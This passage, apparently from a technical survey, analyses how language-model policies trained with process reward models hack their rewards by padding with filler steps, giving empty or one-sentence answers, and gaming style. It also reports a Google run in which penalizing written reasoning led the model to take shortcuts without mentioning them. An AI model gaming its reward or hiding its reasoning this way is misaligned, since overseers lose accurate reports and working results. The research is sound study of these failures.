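A correct solution with five steps scored 0.9 each earns 5 for being correct and 4.5 for its steps, a total of 9.5, while a wrong solution with eleven such steps earns 9.9. Only the maximum response length limits the number of steps. The runs also included a KL penalty, which evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent the padding.

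For example, one problem asked the trained policy for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The response began with a series of headings, such as "Understand pattern." (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers." (0.97) and "Solve." (0.93), with no work under any of them. Toward the end, the steps were single words or an emoji, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146.42. A right answer could have added at most 5 to this total, and each step at most 1, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

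The high scores for headings aren't clearly mistakes, since a success scorer gives a harmless remark the same chance of success that the solution already had. But the policy collects that score again for every such remark. The PRM correctly rated the steps at the end as nearly hopeless, but because its scale runs from 0 to 1, even a score of 0.12 adds to the return.

Gao and colleagues also padded a finished solution by hand, either adding lines like "Step done." to the end or repeating a step from the middle. Both versions had a much higher return than the original, so the rewards already favored padding before training began, and the policy only had to find it by chance.

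Padding has also appeared outside mathematics. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a passage of text. When the final answer was right, a scorer gave each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passage supported it and −1 if not. The models began to write sentences that were correct but added no information. Negative scores don't prevent this, because such sentences still earn +1.

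To discourage such sentences, Nie and colleagues lowered the reward for any sentence that closely resembled an earlier one, and separately penalized repeated phrases. Removing the first penalty lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer score from 62.3 to 61.1, and removing the second lowered it to 54.7. Literal repetition seems to have been the bigger problem, although these scores measure answer quality, not the amount of padding.

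### Thinking without solving

Cheng and colleagues used a PRM that can give negative scores, so a bad step can lower the policy's total reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems with the standard summed return. The PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, was good for its time, with an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench.

Training collapsed at step 25, after only 1,600 problems with eight solutions each. By step 80, the policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from an initial 39.5% to around 30%. A second run, which added an answer reward for a tenth of the problems, collapsed at the same point.

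The nine-step solution described earlier comes from this work and suggests why. Its first three steps, which only discuss the problem, had positive returns, while the steps that attempted the calculation had negative ones, so the update made the discussion more likely and the calculation less likely. Over many such updates, the policy learned to talk about a problem without solving it. Steps that only discuss the problem rarely contain mistakes, so a scorer that checks for mistakes will tend to rate them highly.

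The PRM alone can't explain the early collapse, because training with the same PRM stayed stable for more than 200 steps under the min-form return, which credits a solution with roughly its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues also point out that learning a highly scored pattern isn't always bad. A policy that learns to check results and backtrack from dead ends, for example, may reason better.

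### One step or none

Under the min-form return, a policy gains nothing by padding, but every extra step is a risk because it can lower the minimum and never raise it. Suppose a careful ten-step solution has nine steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.6. Its return is 0.6, which is lower than the return of a one-line response scored 0.7.

In the min-form run that used only the PRM, this kind of exploit appeared at step 270. The rate of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM's reward rose. Cheng and colleagues found that policies in this state write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. They saw this in every run that used only the PRM, and they consider it inevitable with current discriminative PRMs. Such a PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect that nothing follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and would be harmless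 at the start of a longer response.

The baseline discussed earlier led to a related exploit, in which the policy wrote the whole solution as a single step. The PRM then had only one step to score, so its feedback no longer distinguished good parts of the solution from bad ones.

### Two PRMs with different labels

Gadetsky and colleagues used the same training method to compare two PRMs built on the same language model and the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, and the other, uPRM, learned without any. They trained three policies with each PRM, using three random seeds, and planned 532 iterations per run. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and what happened in the runs that used no answer reward.

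| Policy | Checked answers only | Human-label PRM only | uPRM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed within 50 iterations | 54.3%, no sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% before collapse, after several hundred iterations | 47.3%, no sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed around iteration 30 | 48.6% before hacking, around iteration 100 |

The two entries marked "before" come from the last usable checkpoint. They show that a PRM can improve a policy for a while and still be open to exploitation later. Before it collapsed, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had improved with the human-label PRM and even did slightly better than its uPRM counterpart on one of the three benchmarks. But someone has to notice the collapse to go back to the right checkpoint.

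The policies trained with the two PRMs also failed differently. With the human-label PRM, they ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, such as a pair of line breaks, for a return of about 0.65. Much later in some runs, the policy switched to continuing the instructions in the prompt, which is no more useful than a blank response. For example, it added a remark about when to put the final answer in a box.

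When trained with uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, and uPRM scored this response 0.99. Asked a question about counting triangles, it stated the triangle inequality, which uPRM scored 0.94. Gadetsky and colleagues call this hacking milder because the text is relevant and true, though neither response answers the question.

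They then tested whether the difference came from the labels or from the way uPRM learns, which involves reinforcement learning. They had uPRM label the steps in PRM800K and trained a new PRM on those labels by supervised learning, as they had trained the human-label PRM. When they used the new PRM to train Qwen2.5-7B, the policy wrote a complete solution as a single long step instead of giving empty responses.

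This suggests that the type of exploit depends mainly on the pattern of labels. However, the test covers only one policy and doesn't show which feature of the human labels made blank text score so well. The new exploit, a lone opening step, can't be a correct solution, whereas uPRM's own exploit puts a complete solution in one paragraph. That defeats the purpose of scoring steps, but the solution can still be right, as in the example that Gadetsky and colleagues print.

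The collapse on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was probably fast partly because of the training settings. Cheng and colleagues trained the same policy with a human-label PRM and the min-form return, and their run lasted until step 270. Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the learning rate for such runs and built their PRM on a different language model. Their comparison between the two PRMs is still fair because both ran under identical conditions, but a figure like "50 iterations" can't be attributed to human labels alone.

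### Style

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs by editing existing solutions, searching for token strings that raise the scores of wrong solutions, and training policies on the PRMs' scores. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, an open success scorer. They scored each solution by its lowest step score with the Qwen PRM and by its last step score with the Skywork PRMs.

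The first test used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench. Some edits changed only the wording, so the score should stay the same. Others broke the link between the solution and the problem or inserted an unfounded assumption, so the score should fall. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
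| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs pass the test on wording but respond unevenly to the other edits. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent text and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score falls by 0.85 when the numbers in the question are changed, even though the solution remains exactly as fluent. Some of the other edits also aren't clear errors. In one printed example, the inserted text assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before, which may not invalidate anything.

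The results for unrelated questions are more worrying but hard to interpret. The paper's discussion describes the Skywork PRM as reliably detecting the mismatch, with a typical score drop of about 0.8, and the Qwen PRM as mostly missing it. The average drops suggest the opposite. Whichever is right, the average drops are small for a solution that has nothing to do with the question. This could be a serious weakness in training, because a policy could earn high scores by answering every question with the same sound solution to an easy problem.

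The search for token strings greatly inflated scores only for the smallest PRM. On eight wrong solutions not used in the search, a string of 100 tokens raised the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM from 0.31 to 0.92. The best strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words like "Therefore". The larger Skywork PRM's average score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

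Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the larger Skywork PRM resists because of its size, and that the Qwen PRM resists because it uses the lowest step score, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another's falls. But the search also failed on the eight solutions it was optimizing for, where the Qwen PRM's score dropped from 0.66 to 0.44. A stronger search might do better, so the failure is weak evidence that the PRM is robust. A policy also doesn't need to find strange strings if it can raise its score with ordinary sentences.

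The training runs applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The policy trained with the Qwen PRM learned to answer every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so the lowest step score is as high as it can be. The policy also gets stuck there, because the rewards give GRPO no training signal when every response in a group gets the same score. Gadetsky and colleagues found very similar responses with uPRM, each consisting of a single opening step.

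With the Skywork PRM, the policy wrote long and elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 exam and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

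$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

Accuracy stayed near zero during training, so the remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning. Most of it presumably comes from other features that survive rephrasing, such as the number of steps or an impressive choice of method. The 43% is also uncertain, because rephrasing can change more than style. The natural control would be to rephrase the untrained policy's solutions and see whether their scores also fall.

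Rephrasing mattered more for the trained policy's solutions than for the edited solutions, where it had little effect. Part of the difference may come from the PRMs, since the editing test used the larger Skywork model and the training run used the smaller one. But the same PRM could also produce both results. Ordinary solutions don't favour the few phrasings that the PRM overrates, so rewording them changes their scores little on average. Training pushes the policy towards those phrasings, so rewording its solutions lowers their scores. A PRM whose scores barely change when existing solutions are reworded can therefore still reward style in training.

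The experiment shows that a policy can obtain a nearly perfect score without solving the problems, but not that training on the PRM prevented the policy from learning to solve them. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one right answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter general-purpose model could solve almost none of them to begin with, which left training with hardly any correct solutions to reinforce. An answer reward might have achieved just as little, and the paper doesn't report a run with one. The runs by Cheng and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues are better evidence of how this training affects learning, because their policies could often solve the problems. Accuracy in those runs often rose before the policies began to exploit the reward.

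### Sudden and gradual failure

Many of these failures are easy to notice. When the runs of Gadetsky and colleagues collapsed, reward jumped, length dropped sharply and the model moved suddenly away from its starting point. Anyone watching those curves could stop the run without checking any answers.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports a failure that would be much harder to spot. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, played ALFWorld, a text game in which the player types commands to complete household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM scored each action by the success expected to follow it, estimated from 10,000 recorded attempts. After 400 training steps, the policy's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its process reward on validation data kept rising.

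At 70%, the policy was still playing the game reasonably well, and the reward curve didn't show the decline. Choudhury tried to detect it by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, since PRMs with different errors might disagree about an exploit, but all of their scores kept rising. They may have shared the same errors because they had learned from similar attempts at the same game. Measuring actual success revealed the problem, but that requires playing the games to the end.

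Retraining the PRM worked better. After each round, Choudhury trained a new PRM on new attempts from the latest policy. Over three rounds, success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Progress levelled off within each round as the policy moved beyond what its PRM had been trained to score, then resumed with the next PRM.

Even checking final answers doesn't always give much warning of a collapse. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the min-form return and answer rewards for a tenth of the problems, but doubled the weight of the step rewards. For 360 training steps, only wrong solutions were highly repetitive. At step 361, the answer check began accepting some long, repetitive solutions too. By step 365, accuracy and reward had collapsed. Those five updates used about 2,500 solutions.

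The answer check rewarded these repetitive solutions because their answers were right, and the PRM didn't give them low scores, probably because its training data contained nothing like them. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the answer reward from any solution that a simple measure of repetition flagged, but the policy then repeated itself in ways that the measure didn't detect.

### Penalties on written reasoning

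All of these policies raised their reward by changing what they wrote, and in most cases the change was easy to see. Training on written reasoning can also have an effect that is harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

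This experiment penalized shortcuts and did not use a PRM to score solution steps for correctness, so it can't show how often step scores would have the same effect. There is also reason to expect less of this effect in mathematics, because the written step is the work itself. A policy that stops writing 5x = 6x − 7 and writes 5x = 6x − 14 instead has corrected the error.

Other steps describe how the policy is reaching its answer, and these are more comparable to Google's run. Suppose a policy writes "I recall that the answer is 14, so I will work toward that", and a PRM gives the step a low score because it isn't valid reasoning. Training will make the sentence less likely. It may also make the policy less likely to rely on a remembered answer, but the reward doesn't require that. The policy could omit the sentence, still work toward 14, and receive a higher score for a solution that shows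 less of how it reached the answer.

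## Limiting the return: clipping, differences and the minimum

Padding is rewarded whenever an extra step raises the return of the steps already written. Under the summed return, any step with a positive score does this. Researchers have proposed three ways to prevent it. Clip caps each step's reward at zero, Delta makes the later scores cancel out, and the min-form return replaces the sum with roughly the lowest score. The examples reuse the four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, with γ and α set to 1 and no answer reward unless stated otherwise.

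### Clip

Gao and colleagues proposed Clip and Delta after their policy had learned to fill its solutions with headings and emoji. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step score s_k and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With η = 0.7, the four step rewards are 0, 0, −0.4 and −0.1. A heading scored 0.98 now gets a reward of 0, and a filler step scored 0.12 gets −0.58, so padding can never raise the total.

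However, Clip discards all differences between scores above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a step scored 0.99 receives the same reward as one scored 0.71, so the policy learns which steps to avoid but not which of two acceptable steps is better. The threshold also has to suit the problem. If a success scorer gives the sound steps of a very hard problem only 0.3, each one receives a penalty of 0.4, and the policy can reduce its total penalty by writing fewer of them.

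### Delta

Delta rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next one. For a solution of K steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no step reward because Gao and colleagues consider the answer reward sufficient guidance there. In the example, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. They look odd one by one, since the second step earns the most precisely because a bad step follows it. The returns make more sense. Adding up the rewards from step k onward gives

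$$G_k = (s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + (s_{K-2} - s_{K-1}) + s_{K-1} = s_k.$$

Every score after s_k appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so only s_k survives. The four returns are therefore 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0. With the weight α and the answer reward R restored, the return is

$$G_k = \alpha s_k + R \quad \text{for } k < K, \qquad G_K = R.$$

Each step before the last is credited only with its own score and the answer reward. For these steps, this is the same as giving the step rewards a discount factor of 0 and leaving the answer reward undiscounted. It discards the evidence that later scores can provide about an earlier step, which Agrawal and colleagues found useful. Less evidence should be lost with a success scorer, whose score for a step already estimates how the remaining steps will go.

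The cancellation is exact only when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the first step's return is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.3 ≈ 0.79 instead of 0.9, because each later score slightly lowers the return of the steps before it. This seldom matters, since training usually uses γ = 1.

Under Delta, the policy can still gain by replacing a useful step with filler. If it writes a heading scored 0.98 instead of a useful step scored 0.90, that step's return rises by 0.08. Gao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for a right answer, so the swap raises the expected total reward only if it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than 1.6 percentage points. Delta therefore depends on the answer reward to keep the policy working toward an answer, and bounding the return doesn't by itself guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

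Gao and colleagues also combined the two methods, clipping the scores first and then taking differences.

| Step | Score | Clip: reward | Clip: return | Delta: reward | Delta: return | Both: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clip alone also penalizes the two good steps for the third step's shortfall. The combination penalizes only the third step, by the amount it falls below the threshold.

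### The minimum

Cheng and colleagues started from the way developers use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, which is often to rank each solution by its lowest step score. In PURE, they ask reinforcement learning to maximize the same quantity:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min(s_1, \dots, s_K)\right].$$

If w is the position of the lowest score, the steps before w led to it, and the steps after w cannot change the minimum. Cheng and colleagues therefore define the return as

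$$G_t = \begin{cases} s_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

In the example this gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. To get such returns from ordinary training software, which adds rewards up, they multiply each score by a weight that is large for low scores:

$$r^*_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\, s_i.$$

The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the lowest score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−s_w/T) turns the weight of step i into

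$$\frac{e^{-(s_i - s_w)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-(s_j - s_w)/T}}.$$

For every step except the worst, s_i − s_w is positive, so the numerator shrinks to zero as T approaches zero. The worst step's numerator stays at 1, and it ends up with all the weight. Adding up the transformed rewards from step t onward then gives s_w if the worst step is still to come and 0 if it has passed, which is the min-form return. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1, which comes close:

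| Step | Score | Weight | Transformed reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.944 | 0.283 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.03 |

The weights add up to 1, so the total of about 0.32 is a weighted average of the scores and must lie between the lowest and highest score, however many steps the solution has. At a very high temperature, all the weights are equal and the total is the plain average, 0.65. Filler steps can still raise the total slightly at T = 0.1, where adding a hundred of them scored 0.95 would raise it from 0.32 to 0.40.

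With scores between 0 and 1, the third step has a return of 0.31 in the last column, although it is the worst of the four, and the better step after it has a return close to 0. The baseline that Cheng and colleagues subtract is very small, so the update would make the third step more likely. The min-form return therefore needs a PRM that can also give negative scores, as theirs does. Rescaling the example's scores to run from −1 to 1 gives 0.8, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2, and the returns at T = 0.1 become −0.40, −0.40, −0.40 and 0.00. The update now makes the first three steps less likely and leaves the fourth alone.

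The two good steps at the start are still penalized as much as the bad one. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their method with the nine-step solution in which three steps of preliminary thinking had earned large positive returns. With the transformed rewards at T = 1, all nine returns are negative, and the first incorrect step, the fifth, has the lowest at −0.32. But applying the formula to the same scores at T = 0.1, the temperature used in training, gives each of the first five steps about −0.66, so the first mistake no longer stands out from the four highly scored steps before it. The PRM's feedback is then much like an answer reward, which penalizes every step of a failed solution. The main difference is that steps after the worst one aren't penalized.

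### Charging for length

A simpler idea is to make long solutions expensive. Gao and colleagues considered two versions. Length normalization divides each score by the number of steps,

$$r_k = \frac{s_k}{K},$$

so the first step's return is the average score. A length penalty subtracts a charge from each step. They describe the charge as constant, but their formula multiplies it by the step's position:

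$$r_k = s_k - k\,c.$$

The table gives the first step's return for the example solution, the same solution with ten filler steps added, and a version that stops halfway.

| Return | Original solution | Ten steps scored 0.95 added | Stopped after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 2.60 | 12.10 | 1.70 |
| Length penalty, c = 0.05 | 2.10 | 6.85 | 1.55 |
| Length normalization | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
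| Clip, η = 0.7 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Exact minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Normalization limits the return, since an average can't exceed the highest score, but adding a filler step that scores above the current average still raises the return. With the length penalty, filler scored 0.95 continues to add to the return until step 19. A larger penalty would stop this sooner, but it applies to sound steps as well as filler. Even at c = 0.05, a sound twenty-fifth step scored 0.95 has a reward of −0.30.

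Gao and colleagues checked this on a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards among brothers. They repeated the last line of a finished solution, "The answer is: 110". With enough repetitions, the padded version scored higher than the original under both the penalty and normalization. Versions padded with nonsense or a repeated middle step also scored higher under the penalty, while Clip and Delta kept their returns bounded. The researchers edited these solutions by hand, and the training comparison includes neither the penalty nor normalization, so it is unknown how quickly a policy would learn to pad its solutions in these ways.

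A discount factor below 1 also favours short solutions, because it shrinks a late answer reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, call this use of discounting largely unexplored. It would not have been enough to keep solutions short for Gao and colleagues' policy, because at γ = 0.9 an endless run of steps scored 0.95 each is worth 9.5, almost twice the reward they gave for a right answer.

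Clip and the minimum have another weakness, shown in the last column of the table. Both give a higher return to the solution that stops after two steps, because stopping there leaves out the weak steps. A reward for the right answer would discourage this, since the policy would lose that reward by stopping early, but nothing in a run on step scores alone does.

### How much the fixes gained

Gao and colleagues tested Clip and Delta in the same PPO setup in which raw step scores had more than halved the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. All runs included the answer reward, and the figures are for the final model after five epochs.

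| Reward | MATH, most probable token | MATH, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Answer reward and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Answer reward and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Answer reward and both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The fixes clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less certain that the PRM then improved accuracy. When the policy always picks the most probable token, the largest gain over the answer reward alone is 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems. The choice of test problems alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.65 points, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varies between repeated runs.

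The comparison across six models is more informative. When the models always chose the most probable token, adding both fixes to the answer reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, averaging about +0.4. With sampling, all six models improved, by 1.2 points on average. A gain that small would mean little in one model, but gains in all six are unlikely to be chance. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by only about 0.1 points on average, so the step scores seem to have made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve.

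In Cheng and colleagues' tests of the min-form return, training on PRM scores alone worked about as well as training on answer rewards alone. They report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks with the PRM and 48.3% with answer rewards. However, the five scores they list for the PRM run also average 48.3%, so either the reported average or one of the scores must be a misprint. Even a one-point gain would be small, since two more correct answers on AMC23, a 40-problem competition set, would raise the average by that much. The PRM run scored 1.8 points higher than the answer-reward run on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3 points lower on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

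All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the policy's usual performance. Reporting only the best checkpoint also leaves out the end of the PRM run, in which the policy began to exploit the PRM at step 270 of a planned 500. Picking the best checkpoint also requires reference answers, which a developer who uses a PRM because they lack such answers would not have.

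The gain in speed is more impressive. On a 500-problem MATH test, the runs that used the PRM matched the accuracy of the answer-reward run in about 30% of the training steps, and the PRM-only run did so at half the learning rate. Using a PRM adds work, since the 7-billion-parameter model has to score every solution and someone first has to label its training data. But on problems where sampling solutions takes most of the compute, training for fewer steps would still save a meaningful amount.

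The evidence for the choice of temperature is weaker. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 230 steps at three temperatures, with answer rewards for a tenth of the problems. The average accuracy was 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. Most of the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 comes from four problems on two small exams. On all five benchmarks, the scores listed for T = 0.1 are also identical to those of the run that used only PRM scores, so one of the two sets is probably mislabelled. Three methods for estimating advantages, GAE, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar training curves with the min-form return, although GAE's forward and backward passes took about 30% longer because of its critic.

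### Is summation the main cause?

In the paper's conference version, Cheng and colleagues call the summed return the "primary cause" of reward hacking with PRMs. Later reviews have largely adopted this view. Yang and colleagues repeat it, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further, describing the min-form return as solving the problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) also credits the min-form return with better-calibrated process rewards, but this can't be right for a fixed PRM, because its scores don't depend on how the algorithm computes the return.

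The best evidence for the claim is that, with the same policy and PRM, training collapsed far sooner under the summed return than under the min-form return. Summation surely contributed to that early collapse. But the min-form return differs from the sum in two ways. It singles out the worst step, and it keeps the total from growing with the number of steps. The temperature experiment is weak evidence that limiting the total's growth matters more. At T = 1, the transformed total is well above the minimum (−0.14 in the nine-step solution, where the lowest score is −0.70 and the average 0.28), yet the run ended 4.2 points above its starting model. That run used a different policy, so a run with the plain average score as the return would be a better test.

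Other failures come from taking the minimum rather than from summation. For instance, a blank response scored 0.65 gets a higher return than any solution with a step scored below 0.65. Suppose a PRM has a 5% chance of scoring each sound step that low, independently of the other steps. A sound ten-step solution would then score below the blank response 40% of the time, and a sound twenty-step solution 64% of the time.

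The blank response scores so well because the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't distinguish an unfinished answer from the beginning of a finished one. Since none of the scores measures whether the answer is finished, no way of combining them can recover that information. Cheng and colleagues suggest a generative PRM as a possible remedy, but it would need the finished solution as input, because a written critique of an unfinished one has the same limitation.

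A policy can also learn to pad its responses when the reward is a single capped score for the whole response, with no step scores to add up, as Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *PAPO*. A language-model judge read each complete response along with a reference solution and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on that score alone, reached 44.0% on OlympiadBench in the first 300 steps. Then its responses grew much longer while accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, and the judge's score rose to its maximum. They suggest that the judge sometimes gave partial credit to long wrong answers, which made them look better than the rest of their group, so the policy wrote more of them.

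Gadetsky and colleagues provide the most useful test, because they kept the min-form return fixed and changed the scorer. The PRM trained on human labels broke down with all three policies, while uPRM broke down with only one. If summation were the main cause, the min-form return should have prevented the breakdown with both scorers. Similarly, one policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained learned to write a single empty opening sentence, even though its reward was the lowest step score.

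The scorer's errors seem to make reward hacking possible, while the return determines which errors the policy benefits from exploiting. If step rewards are summed, the policy can gain from a small overestimate by collecting it many times. Taking the minimum favors short, safe responses because every risky step could lower the return. No one has yet reported a summed-return run with uPRM. If such a run collapsed as quickly as the one with the human-label PRM, the case against summation would be much stronger.

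## Rewarding the change in expected success

If the step reward is a success scorer's score, a policy can collect nearly the same score again for every harmless remark it adds. Rewarding the change in score instead gives such a remark about 0. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that extra rewards of this kind leave the best policy for a task unchanged if they meet certain conditions. Several recent methods apply their formula to language models, but few meet all the conditions.

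### Why the extra rewards cancel

The proof starts from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. Here the state s_t is the problem plus the first t steps, and a natural potential is the estimated chance of success from that point. Training adds a shaping reward to the true reward for step t:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1}).$$

Over a solution of K steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

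$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^K\Phi(s_K) - \gamma^{K-1}\Phi(s_{K-1})] = \gamma^K\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0).$$

When the step rewards are added up, every intermediate potential cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends only on the problem, so the policy can change the sum only through the potential of the final state.

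*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how the potential of the end state can change which policy is best. In its example, an agent chooses between one end state with a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no true reward. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops prevents this. For a language model, that includes solutions cut off by the length limit. Every solution to a problem then receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, so shaping does not change the ranking of solutions by true reward.

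Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 before the first step and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after the next three, and the fourth step ends the solution. With γ = 1:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Return from shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The rewards sum to −0.5. A three-step solution with potentials of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has rewards of −0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, which also sum to −0.5.

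A step can get a negative reward here without containing an error. Step 2 might be a correct first move in a method that the model is less likely to complete correctly. Step 4 gets −0.3 only because it is last, and the final line of a nearly certain solution would get close to −1, which the answer reward then offsets. Some negative rewards are only noise. If the true chance of success is 0.7 both before and after a step, and each estimate uses 8 rollouts, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.23, so a step that changes nothing will often appear to lose 0.1 or more.

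In the last column, each return is minus the potential before the step, whatever the step does. This return acts as a baseline, so with full returns the shaping reward leaves the average update unchanged. (The Delta rewards of Gao and colleagues also cancel, but the step's own score remains, and the policy can change it.) Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar result for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns. Under certain conditions, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting the table at the potentials. Shaping can therefore give learning a head start, but a PRM that meets all the conditions can't train the policy toward anything beyond the true reward.

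### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, wanted a stronger signal than that. They reward a step for progress, the change in the chance of success when a second model, called the prover, finishes the solution. If Q^μ(s_t) is the chance that prover μ succeeds after step t, the progress is

$$A^{\mu}_t = Q^{\mu}(s_t) - Q^{\mu}(s_{t-1}).$$

The update then weights each step by

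$$Q^{\pi}(s_t) + \alpha A^{\mu}_t,$$

where Q^π is the policy's own chance of success, which training estimates from checked answers.

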